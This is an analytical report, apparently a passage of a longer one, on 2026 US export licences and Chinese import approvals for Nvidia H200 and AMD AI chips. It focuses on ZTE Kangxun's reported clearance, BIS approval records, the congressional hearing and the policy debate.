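About two weeks later, the Chinese government relented and approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s in total by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, four people told Reuters. The approval came in late January, while Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was visiting China. Other companies joined a queue for later approvals. But officials were still deciding on the conditions, and a fifth source said the terms were too restrictive for customers to turn the approvals into orders, according to the account carried by The Standard. Officials had earlier discussed making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase.

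These approvals were closer to agreements in principle than to import permits, because the companies did not yet know what conditions they would have to accept and Nvidia did not yet have US licences to supply them.

### The first US licence and Nvidia's March announcement

In early February Nvidia and US officials were still arguing over the licence terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick deferred to Trump when asked at a hearing whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on their use of the chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

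Later that month Nvidia disclosed that the US government had granted it a licence to ship "small amounts" of H200s to specific Chinese customers, but it had earned nothing from the licence so far. On 24 February David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Ma's *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (2026)).

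Huang sounded much more confident on 17 March, when he told a press conference in San Jose that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" and purchase orders from many companies. He said Nvidia was restarting production of the H200, which it had halted because of regulatory delays. He also told CNBC that both governments had given clearance. Freifeld (2026), in *China Grants Approval to Purchase Nvidia H200 GPUs*, cited a person who confirmed that the Chinese government had approved many customers.

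Freifeld's other sources were less certain. Someone at a Chinese company knew that Nvidia had said the company could now place orders, but not whether the government had given final approval. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington was "not aware of the specifics" and referred questions to "the competent authorities".

Huang was probably right about the US licences and the orders. His claim about Chinese clearance was at best premature, since Reuters reported two months later that no chips had arrived. In May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, again left China out of the company's forecast and said, "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country". Nvidia's forecasts were a better guide than its press conferences because investors can sue a company that misleads them about expected revenue.

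### The buyers cleared by May

On 14 May, as Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Reuters published the first account of who the approved buyers were. Three people told Reuters that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, according to the text reproduced in Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Quartz lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com among them. Reuters did not name the rest, so its report leaves open whether ZTE was one of them.

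The department had also approved a handful of distributors, including the computer maker Lenovo and Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles electronics for other brands. Each buyer could order up to 75,000 chips, either directly from Nvidia or through a distributor. Lenovo confirmed that it was one of several companies with approval to sell the H200 in China under Nvidia's export licence. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and the other companies did not respond.

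BIS's own records, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, make it possible to check much of this. The tables are dated 11 May, three days before the Reuters report, and cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists these entries:

| Buyer | Chipmaker | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nvidia | 75,000 |
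| ByteDance | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Beijing Zitiao, a ByteDance subsidiary | AMD | 75,000 |
| Tencent | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Oriental Power Holdings, a Tencent subsidiary | AMD | 75,000 |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | AMD | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a video platform | AMD | 75,000 |
| Baidu, a search and AI company | Nvidia | 43,000 |
| BYD, a carmaker | Nvidia | 4,000 |

These entries add up to 572,000 chips. BIS approved 879,868 in all, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. The tables list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped", which matches what sources told Reuters.

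The records also show that 75,000 was a ceiling that some buyers did not reach, and that it did not apply to a corporate group as a whole. ByteDance and Tencent each received permission for 150,000 chips, half of them through a subsidiary buying from AMD. Bloomberg Law had reported in March that AMD's chips would count towards each customer's limit. BIS may have dropped that idea, or may have applied the limit to each legal entity separately. In that case, a large group could raise its allowance by applying through another subsidiary. The same question would arise for ZTE and its purchasing arm, ZTE Kangxun.

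The US limit of 75,000 H200s per company was also lower than what Chinese officials had considered in January. It let three companies buy 225,000 in total, a little over half of the 400,000 or more that the Chinese government had conditionally approved for the same three. If those approvals had taken effect, the US government would have been the one restricting sales.

### Who was holding up the chips

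At a Senate hearing on 22 April, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, asked Lutnick whether any H200s had gone to China. Lutnick said the Chinese government had blocked purchases so far to keep Chinese companies' investment "focused on their own domestic industry". On 5 May Coons wrote to Lutnick to ask how many H200s the department had licensed, how many more it planned to license and how many had shipped by the end of April (Office of Senator Coons (2026)).

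Lutnick's explanation leaves out his department's part in the delay. The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* cited sources who described disagreements over the terms in both countries. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026) noted reports of a bottleneck at BIS, where Kessler was reportedly reviewing every application himself. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo later said the review and licensing process had taken more than half a year, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

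Both governments were responsible for the delay in January and February, when Nvidia had few US licences and its customers had no final Chinese approval. By 11 May the US had approved several hundred thousand chips and they still weren't being delivered, so Lutnick's account fits the spring much better than the winter. But one of Reuters' sources said in May that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from their government, and that a change on the US side had partly prompted that guidance. The source did not know exactly what had changed.

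Chinese officials gave no public explanation of their own to compare with Lutnick's. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, did not answer Reuters' questions in January or May. In July Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China's position on US chip exports had been consistent. Liu added that China favoured cooperation and opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In the statement, Liu did not confirm or deny that the government was blocking the H200.

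### The Chinese government's competing aims

Officials did not explain their motives, so the evidence comes from unnamed sources and the terms they proposed. It suggests they had several aims that were difficult to satisfy together.

The main reason for China to let the H200 in was that its AI companies were short of computing power. Reuters reported in January that Huawei and other Chinese companies had chips that rivalled the H20 but lagged far behind the H200. The gap matters most in training. The January approvals went to three companies that were spending billions of dollars on data centres. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, said domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*.

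Imports would also take business from Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before US controls tightened, and Huang said its share had since fallen to effectively zero. That gave Huawei and smaller Chinese suppliers an opening they would have struggled to create themselves. Large customers help a new chipmaker by finding faults in its products and writing software that works well on them. A company that can buy plenty of H200s has much less reason to do this work on a weaker chip. When Nvidia lobbied US officials against the controls, it likewise argued that they helped Chinese chipmakers.

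The proposed ratio of domestic to American chips is good evidence that Chinese officials cared about supporting domestic suppliers. If they had worried only about the safety of Nvidia's chips, making companies buy Huawei's as well would have done little to help. The ratio would have let AI companies get the chips they needed for training while guaranteeing Chinese suppliers some of the money.

There is weaker evidence that officials feared depending on a supplier the US could cut off. In May a single unnamed source told Reuters that China's cabinet, the State Council, had recently issued two regulations on supply-chain security. The source said these had led officials across the government to look for foreign dependencies in critical technology and remove them, and had increased the scrutiny of H200 purchases. Such a fear would be reasonable, because US restrictions had already halted ZTE's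 main operations in 2018 and stopped H20 sales in 2025.

A cut-off would hurt an H200 buyer more slowly than the earlier one hurt ZTE, because the chips it already had would keep running. But the buyer could lose Nvidia's technical support and its source of replacements, and would find it hard to expand. It might also have spent years writing software for chips it could no longer buy. These risks are a good reason to limit purchases, but they don't require a complete ban.

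Reuters' sources said officials in Beijing also worried that hidden vulnerabilities could be added to the chips during their detour through the United States, where the government collects its 25% of the sales. This gave the Chinese government another reason to refuse the chips.

Chinese officials may also have been holding the chips back as a bargaining tactic, a possibility Reuters raised in January. The Trump-Xi summit in May would have been a natural time to make a deal, and Huang joined the US delegation at Trump's invitation. Yet the Chinese government was still withholding approval in early July. This counts somewhat against bargaining as the main motive, though the two sides may have failed to agree on terms.

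### The Information's July report

On 8 July The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a "small number" of H200s. The purchases would help relieve a shortage caused by soaring demand for AI chips.

The plan was still tentative. Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they "may soon" receive permission to buy the chips, according to Sophia, in *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*. The companies had to say how many chips they needed and why they could not use a Chinese alternative. Officials had not decided on a total, but it might be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what companies had requested earlier in the year.

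Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) gives two further conditions from the report. Companies could use the H200s only for training and would have to use Chinese processors for inference. They could process only public data on the H200s, not sensitive data such as information about Chinese customers.

Together these terms would largely reconcile the government's aims. AI companies would get American chips for the work that Chinese chips did worst, and Chinese chipmakers would keep the inference business. The data rule would limit what a hidden vulnerability could expose, although it might also stop ByteDance from training its recommendation systems on users' viewing histories. Enforcement would be difficult because an operator can switch an H200 from training to inference by loading different software.

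The total of 200,000 H200s was modest. The Straits Times, which carried Bloomberg's account, noted that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell processors. If those were GB300s, the H200s would have about a fifth of the data centre's computing power at 8-bit precision. The total was also below the 225,000 H200s that BIS had already approved for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone, so the Chinese limit would now determine how many chips Nvidia could sell.

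The South China Morning Post's own source confirmed that the Chinese government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of chips. The Information did not report that the government had approved a purchase or that any chips were on their way. Coverage of its report named three companies, but not ZTE. Companies on the Chinese list would also have needed US clearance, and Reuters had not named DeepSeek among the cleared buyers in May. Trivium China said it would not treat the plan as a done deal until money and chips started changing hands. That caution was sensible, because the approvals reported in January and March had produced no deliveries by mid-May.

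## The ZTE approval reported on 14 July 2026

In early July 2026, the only Chinese companies publicly known to have US clearance for the H200 were a few internet groups and Lenovo, a distributor. On 14 July, Reuters reported that ZTE Kangxun and two lesser-known companies had also been cleared. The Reuters story appears to be the only original account of ZTE's clearance, and neither BIS nor ZTE seems to have confirmed it since.

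### The Reuters story

Reuters relied on documents and two people familiar with the matter. According to the text in The Standard, the US government had given these permissions:

- ZTE Kangxun could purchase H200s.
- Maginfra, a server maker, could also purchase H200s.
- Zhuhai Hengqin Yunxiang Zhisheng Network Technology, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Kingsoft, could use some AMD chips that rival the H200.

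Reuters did not name the AMD model. Tom's Hardware guessed that it was an MI300X-class chip. The January rule mentions the slightly newer MI325X.

ZTE, Maginfra, Kingsoft, Nvidia, AMD and China's Ministry of Commerce did not respond to Reuters, and BIS did not immediately reply. *中兴等三家公司获美批准购买英伟达H200芯片* (2026), a summary published that night on the Chinese financial site 中财网, also included no comment from the companies. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the approval, since US law keeps licence information confidential and a Chinese buyer has little to gain from publicity while its government is discouraging purchases.

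The story is probably correct. Reuters had documents as well as sources, and BIS records later supported much of Reuters' May report on the first buyers. But Reuters did not describe the documents, and a copy of a licence would be stronger evidence than a distributor's list of customers it believed it could supply.

The two sources also told Reuters that some Chinese cloud companies had recently told partners and clients that they might soon obtain H200s. Reuters took this as a sign of progress in the Chinese government's import reviews. It reported no such progress for ZTE, which needed both Chinese and American permission.

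### A wider set of buyers

The companies Reuters named in May were either internet companies, which would mostly use the chips themselves, or distribution partners, which is how The Decoder described Lenovo and Foxconn. ZTE and Maginfra do not fit neatly into either group because they make equipment for other companies to use. ZTE had also been convicted of export crimes, and none of the internet companies had.

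However, the July story added to what the public knew more than it showed a change in US policy. The records released in November show that BIS had approved sales to the carmaker BYD and the ride-hailing company DiDi by 11 May. BIS was therefore approving a broad range of buyers before Reuters reported on ZTE, and it may have approved ZTE at the same time as the others.

### What is still unknown

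Reuters did not report when BIS approved the sale to ZTE Kangxun, how many chips the approval covered or what conditions came with it. Although it described the three companies as "among the latest" to receive approval, it said only that their clearance had not previously come to light, so the approval could have been weeks or months old by 14 July.

The BIS tables that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November were the best chance of an answer. EconoTimes lists nine buyers from them, and ZTE is not one of the nine. Its list is incomplete, though, as some arithmetic shows:

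Chips approved in total: 879,868

Chips for the nine buyers: 572,000

Remainder: 307,868

If no buyer could have more than 75,000 chips, at least five other buyers must share the remainder. JD.com may be one of them, since Reuters named it in May and it is not among the nine. ZTE Kangxun may be another, in which case BIS approved the sale by 11 May, the date of the tables. Otherwise the approval probably came in the nine weeks between then and the Reuters story. Later reporting does not appear to establish the approval date or give a number of chips for ZTE.

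The licence's own conditions matter more for ZTE than for most buyers. BIS can add terms that are not in the published rule, such as regular reports after delivery or a ban on passing the chips to another company. It could also have required ZTE to give the compliance coordinator access to the chips' usage records. It is not known whether BIS added any of these terms.

It is also unclear which company would sell ZTE the chips. The tables record approvals that Nvidia received for named buyers, so Nvidia probably holds the licence for ZTE too. But Quartz reported that distributors such as Lenovo can also sell the H200 under Nvidia's licence, so ZTE could be buying through one of them.

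A company named in a licensing document may not use the goods itself. In a statement accompanying an earlier release of licence data to the same House committee, BIS (2023) explained that companies on the Entity List sometimes appear in applications only as intermediaries, and that exporters leave a substantial number of licences partly unused. ZTE is no longer on the Entity List, but the same caution applies.

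### Why ZTE would want the chips

ZTE could use H200s to train its own AI models, rent out computing power, or build servers for customers. Building servers is probably the most valuable of these uses to ZTE.

In *筑基互联网构建最佳合作伙伴生态*, a brochure for internet companies, ZTE says it aims to lead in network connectivity and "intelligent computing". The product section starts with chip development, then covers servers, storage and data-centre equipment. A separate section presents complete AI computing systems. ZTE is thus trying to sell most of what goes into an AI data centre, including to the kind of company that Reuters named as an H200 buyer in May.

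This business matters to ZTE because its older business of supplying telephone carriers depends on how much they spend on their networks. But servers usually earn thinner margins than network equipment, so the growth in computing may account for part of the 46% fall in ZTE's net profit in the first half of 2026. H200 servers could improve margins if customers will pay a premium for scarce chips.

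Customers who want to train models often prefer Nvidia chips because many AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving that software to another company's chips takes time and can introduce errors. Without Nvidia's chips, ZTE can offer these customers only servers with Chinese processors, including its own.

Although ZTE's own chips compete with the H200, the terms that Chinese officials were considering in July would let ZTE sell a customer H200 servers for training a model and servers with its own chips for running the finished model. ZTE's engineers could also use a few H200s to find weaknesses in their own designs.

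ZTE also develops AI models, called Nebula, for work such as writing software and managing telephone networks. These would not need a very large number of H200s. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text, the calculation is:

Operations needed: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

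Speed of 4,000 H200s at 16 bits: 4,000 × 990 trillion × 40% = 1.58 × 10¹⁸ per second

Training time: about 4 million seconds, or 46 days

The 40% allows for time the chips spend waiting for data and for each other. So 4,000 chips, the number BIS approved for BYD, could train a fairly large model in under seven weeks. Experiments and failed runs would add time, but a company whose main business is not AI models would struggle to keep tens of thousands of H200s in use with its own training.

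The cost supports the same conclusion. At the late-2025 price of about $27,000 each, 4,000 chips would cost $108 million, which ZTE could pay from its annual research budget of roughly $3.3 billion. The full 75,000 would cost about $2 billion, or a tenth of ZTE's revenue in 2025 and five times its net profit for the first half of 2026. ZTE's operations used slightly more cash than they generated in that half-year, and its *二〇二六年半年度报告* (2026) announced no interim dividend. ZTE would be unlikely to spend $2 billion on chips unless customers had already agreed to buy the servers.

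However, ZTE may not be able to sell H200 servers to its biggest existing customers, the state-owned telephone carriers. If Chinese officials kept the exclusions they were considering in January, ZTE's best customers for the servers would be private companies, mainly internet groups. Several of those already had their own US clearance.

ZTE could not sell the servers abroad either. According to its brochure, it operates in more than 160 countries and regions, and it hopes to expand in the European data-centre market. But the January rule in the Federal Register (2026) keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which would include ZTE's foreign subsidiaries.

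### Final user or server builder

The press tended to assume that ZTE would keep the chips. Tom's Hardware, for example, questioned whether many H200s would reach "ZTE's data centers". Reuters did not say in its report where the chips would go.

A server maker may buy H200s to build into servers for other companies. Nvidia commonly sells the chips mounted on a circuit board, often eight at a time, and the server maker adds ordinary processors, storage, networking, power supplies and cooling. An internet company that wants H200s will often buy the finished server from a server maker, so a licence for the internet company may have to name the server maker as well.

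Several details suggest that ZTE's clearance was of this kind. ZTE Kangxun buys and assembles components for the rest of the group. Maginfra, the other company reported in the same story as cleared for H200s, makes servers. Reuters wrote that both could "purchase" chips, whereas Kingsoft's subsidiary could "use" them, although this may only be a reporter's wording. BIS has also cleared at least one company, New Matrix, to build H200 servers, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

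There are also reasons to think ZTE was a final user. ZTE has its own uses for the chips, and it would be normal for a purchasing department to buy them for its parent company. In May Reuters carefully distinguished distributors from buyers, and it did not call ZTE a distributor in July. The BIS tables show that companies well outside the AI industry obtained approval to buy chips. The server-builder explanation still seems a little more likely, but the number of chips approved in the licence could overturn it. An approval for 2,000 chips would suggest that ZTE wanted them for itself, while one for 75,000 would strongly suggest resale.

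### What the checks would have to establish

BIS said in January that the Chinese purchaser must have "adopted export compliance procedures, including customer screening" (quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026). ZTE could meet that condition more easily than most Chinese companies, because its earlier crimes led it to spend years building a compliance department under American supervision. But ZTE had compliance procedures in 2017 and was still untruthful, so the seller would need evidence that its procedures work.

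The first step is to know which company is buying. ZTE Kangxun is easy to identify, but it belongs to a group with many affiliates. A list of prohibited suppliers that Georgia Tech published in August 2026 includes ZTE Kangxun along with a microelectronics company, a software company and a hotel investment company linked to ZTE. A seller would want to know which of these could receive an H200 from ZTE Kangxun's warehouse. The FCC complained in August that ZTE had left affiliates out of an official filing, which suggests that ZTE's own answer might be incomplete.

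The seller would also have to track each chip to a specific site. In the Iran scheme, American suppliers lost track of their parts once they entered ZTE's general stock. Nvidia could ask ZTE to match each H200's serial number to a server and each server to an address, and an inspector could then check a sample. This is much more practical for a few thousand expensive chips than for the many routers and small components that ZTE bought for its networks.

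The military check is harder. The end-use rules in eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy* (2026), the government's online copy of the regulations, cover items that support the development, production or maintenance of military equipment, as well as components put into weapons. Training a model to help engineers design a missile would count, even if the chips never left a civilian data centre.

For ZTE, the most obvious concern is the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the missile and rocket group with an indirect stake in the company. That stake does not make ZTE a military user, but the group's institutes clearly have a use for computing power. A serious check would involve finding out whether any of them has access to ZTE's data centres, as a paying customer or through joint research, and whether ZTE does work for the armed forces or the national police. ZTE's absence from the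 Pentagon's list does not rule out either possibility.

In a compliance statement, ZTE rules out business with any party in Iran, Syria, North Korea, Cuba or three Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine, even when no American goods are involved. But the chip rule also requires a list of intended remote users from Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, which ZTE's ban does not cover. ZTE would have to screen those customers separately if it rented out H200s.

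The checks change considerably with ZTE's role:

| What ZTE does with the chips | Whose use the seller must examine | What the compliance coordinator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own models | ZTE's | The data centre, its logs and ZTE's staff |
| Rents out computing time | Each customer's | ZTE's customer records and logs, but not what customers do with their models |
| Builds servers for a customer | The server customer's | The sale and delivery, but little after that |

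If ZTE keeps the chips, the main issue is its troubled record, which the coordinator and the suspended denial order directly address. If ZTE sells servers containing the chips, its honesty still matters at the point of sale, but most of the later risk comes from a customer that is under no such supervision. The suspended order would give ZTE a strong reason to choose its customers carefully, but no power to inspect a customer's data centre two years later.

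ZTE also could not build H200 servers first and look for buyers afterwards, because BIS normally refuses later transfers within China. ZTE would need a customer already named in the licence, such as an internet group with its own approval. It is unclear whether BIS would count the chips against ZTE's limit, the customer's or both. If the chips counted only against ZTE's limit, a customer could use ZTE to obtain more than 75,000 chips.

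### Reactions to ZTE's clearance

There was little public reaction to ZTE's part in the story. The company does not seem to have issued a statement, and there appear to be no reports of a share movement comparable to the fall after the bribery report in December 2025. The H200 story reached the Chinese financial site late in the evening, after the Shenzhen and Hong Kong markets had closed. Permission to buy chips that might never arrive would not necessarily change what investors thought ZTE was worth.

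Chinese officials said nothing publicly about ZTE either, so it was unclear whether the Ministry of Commerce would issue the end-user statement that ZTE needed to use its US approval.

The story came out on the day that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) mentions ZTE's clearance in its account of the hearing, but it quotes Kessler only on the small total number of shipments. When the committee's chair, Brian Mast, released the licence records in November, the announcement singled out Alibaba and Tencent because the Pentagon lists them as Chinese military companies. ZTE is not on that list, so it was a less convenient example despite its criminal record.

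This is a marked change from 2018, when the Senate tried to restore the penalties on ZTE. Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State, was still pressing for action against the company as a senator in 2022, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the approval. Any State Department recommendation on the licence is confidential.

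## The dispute over selling H200s to Chinese firms

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026, the day of the ZTE report, to ask for a bigger budget. Members of both parties instead pressed him on how Chinese companies were getting American chips. People in Washington had been arguing about the H200 for seven months by then, mostly over whether selling it would hold back Huawei or speed up Chinese AI.

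### The hearing of 14 July

Kessler's prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), did not mention the H200. He took credit for raising BIS penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and for helping to indict three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert AI servers through Southeast Asia. But he told the committee that his enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle, and asked to increase their number from 299 to 669, and those stationed abroad from 25 to 65. BIS depends on these staff to check where licensed chips end up, so his request supports the critics' claim that the agency cannot police the sales it is approving.

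When members asked about the H200, Kessler said exports so far were minimal and his department had given Congress a confidential list of applications. The congressional news service Legis1 (2026) put the value of approved H200 licences at about $10 billion, which would buy about 370,000 chips at the late-2025 price of $27,000 each. BIS's May records show more than twice as many, but that count includes AMD's chips.

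Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the licences themselves. He said Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In a July 2025 letter, he and another Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had already condemned the use of chip controls as leverage (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration*, 2025). Meeks also complained that BIS had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list.

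Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked Kessler why BIS's recent guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries seemed to let them keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. "That is just a frickin' circle that you talk in," Huizenga replied. Another Republican, Young Kim of California, warned that Chinese companies could get American-designed chips through overseas foundry subsidiaries, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

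The criticism was bipartisan, as news reports said, but the two parties made different complaints. In the reported exchanges, Huizenga and Kim objected to the leakage of chips that BIS had not licensed, and a member could share that objection while still supporting licensed H200 sales.

Kessler also said that Biden's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, the "diffusion rule", was not worth replacing, but he promised other rules on chips and AI. BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

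### The case for selling

The administration and Nvidia argue that the United States is better off if Chinese companies depend on American chips rather than Huawei's. Much of the argument is about software. Developers who train models on Nvidia's chips write their code for its CUDA platform, and many publish tools that make CUDA more useful to other developers. If Chinese developers did the same for Huawei, its software would improve and the company could offer other countries a complete alternative. Defending sales of the weaker H20 on CNBC in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

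Nvidia's sales would also take customers from Huawei, which needs revenue to design its next chips and large production runs to bring down costs. White House officials believed Huawei was already a serious competitor, according to a news report that the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted in a letter to Lutnick. They had concluded that CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links many of its Ascend chips, performed as well as NVL72, Nvidia's system of Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If they were right, refusing to sell the H200 would do little to limit China's supply of AI chips and would leave the Chinese market to Huawei.

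Supporters add that the money from selling H200s to China helps to pay for American research, because Nvidia has to spend billions of dollars on a new generation of chips before it sells any. American companies also keep the best chips, since Blackwell and Rubin remain off limits to China.

The last point is hard to reconcile with the first two. In December 2025 Huang said that Chinese customers would not accept weakened chips, "so we should offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*. A chip good enough to win customers from Huawei would also help Chinese AI companies compete with American ones. The administration quickly changed its view of which chips were acceptable. In July 2025 Lutnick described the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and five months later Trump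 approved the H200, which is from the generation just before Blackwell.

### The case against

Critics argue that selling H200s relieves the one shortage that holds Chinese AI developers back. China has plenty of engineers, data and electricity, and its large technology companies have money, but they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for his company than funding. Chinese companies' orders for more than two million H200s are further evidence of the shortage.

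Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel that selling China cutting-edge AI chips was like selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). The comparison fits Blackwell better than the H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best chip. David Feith of the Hudson Institute also urged the Senate Banking Committee to keep controls strong, in *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

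Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, went further in September, saying that everyone who had testified before the House Intelligence Committee had recognised the H200 decision as a dangerous mistake (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressman Cohen Questions Intelligence Experts on Export Controls on Sensitive Computer Chips*, 2026). Members of Congress choose the witnesses, so their agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

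On military use, critics argue that the US government cannot reliably distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. The House Select Committee on China cited DeepSeek as an example. Nvidia treated the company as an ordinary commercial customer and gave it extensive technical help, while evidence grew that the Chinese military and security services were using DeepSeek's models. The committee added that Chinese law compels every organisation to cooperate with state intelligence.

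Huang replied that "we don't have to worry", because the Chinese military would not build its systems on American technology that the United States could cut off. This is a fair point about hardware that an army has to maintain for decades, but a much weaker one about trained models. If a civilian company trains a model on H200s and publishes the weights, the army can run the model on Chinese chips even after a US cut-off.

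A military laboratory could probably get a few hundred Nvidia chips by smuggling them, so refusing licences would not completely cut the army off from American hardware. The larger concern is therefore civilian models that take thousands of chips to train, which the army can then use. Smuggling also gives critics a reason to distrust Nvidia's assurances. After prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to Lutnick. They asked him to investigate whether Huang's remarks on smuggling had misled the officials who granted the China licences (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026).

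Critics also reject the argument that Nvidia's research depends on sales to China. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from the lobbying arm of a think tank that favours a hard line on China, points out that customers outside China want more AI chips than they can get. Nvidia's accounts also support the critics. Its revenue for the year to January 2026 was about $216 billion, so $10 billion of licensed H200 sales would add less than 5%, and its profit was already several times its research budget.

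Finally, critics doubt that American sales would slow China's efforts to build its own chip industry. The Chinese government had been subsidising chipmakers for years before the 2022 controls. In 2026 it held back H200 imports, considered making buyers purchase Chinese chips as well, and planned to reserve inference for domestic processors. Such a government will not let Nvidia take the whole market. But the controls helped Huawei, because private companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to buy Chinese chips and make them work.

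### Huawei's chips and output

On paper the H200 is clearly better than anything Huawei was due to sell before late 2027. The table uses the ratings for the 910C and the plans that Huawei published in September 2025 for its later chips:

| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | planned for early 2026 | about 8,000 | 1,600 |
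| Ascend 950DT | planned for late 2026 | about 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960 | planned for late 2027 | about 16,000 | 9,600 |

The two 950 chips are better for training than one would expect from their scores, because they can train at 8-bit precision while the 910C normally has to use 16 bits. But their planned speed at 8 bits is about half the H200's.

The White House's comparison with Blackwell was between whole systems, which contain very different numbers of chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 384 chips, more than five times as many as the 72 in Nvidia's NVL72, to get the same result. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it also uses roughly four times as much electricity. China can supply the electricity but has more trouble making the chips, because its foundries cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Huawei also needs fast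 memory that few companies can make.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, even within the administration. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Six months later, White House officials were relying on an estimate of a few million for 2026. Bloomberg had reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. These figures cover different years, and the higher ones are forecasts or plans, but a rise from 200,000 to a few million in one year would be extraordinary for a company with such trouble getting parts. Officials arguing for H200 sales had a reason to prefer the largest figure, and Kessler had a reason in 2025 to show that the controls were working.

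### How much computing power the sales would add

The best-known outside estimate came in December 2025 from IFP, the think tank that favours tight controls. IFP calculated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted. The ranges are wide because IFP varied its assumptions about Chinese demand and how far developers would adopt Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.

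IFP made this estimate before BIS wrote the rule that set the 50% limit on volume and the cap of 75,000 chips per buyer. IFP also did not assume that the Chinese government would block most purchases. Its figures are a reasonable guide to what might have happened in an open market, but they greatly overstate the effect of the policy that followed.

McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations fellow who argued against the sales, estimated that all of Huawei's chips together would provide about 5% as much computing power as all of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production. The share falls because Nvidia is improving its chips faster than Huawei and makes far more of them.

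BIS's May records allow a more direct estimate. Suppose that all 879,868 approved chips reached China and that each had the H200's score:

Licensed chips: 879,868 × 15,832 = 13.9 billion TPP

This is slightly low, because AMD's best licensable chip scores higher than the H200. The next table compares that total with a year of 910C production at the three levels above, taking "a few million" as three million. It also shows the effect of 200,000 H200s, roughly the upper limit that Chinese officials were considering in July.

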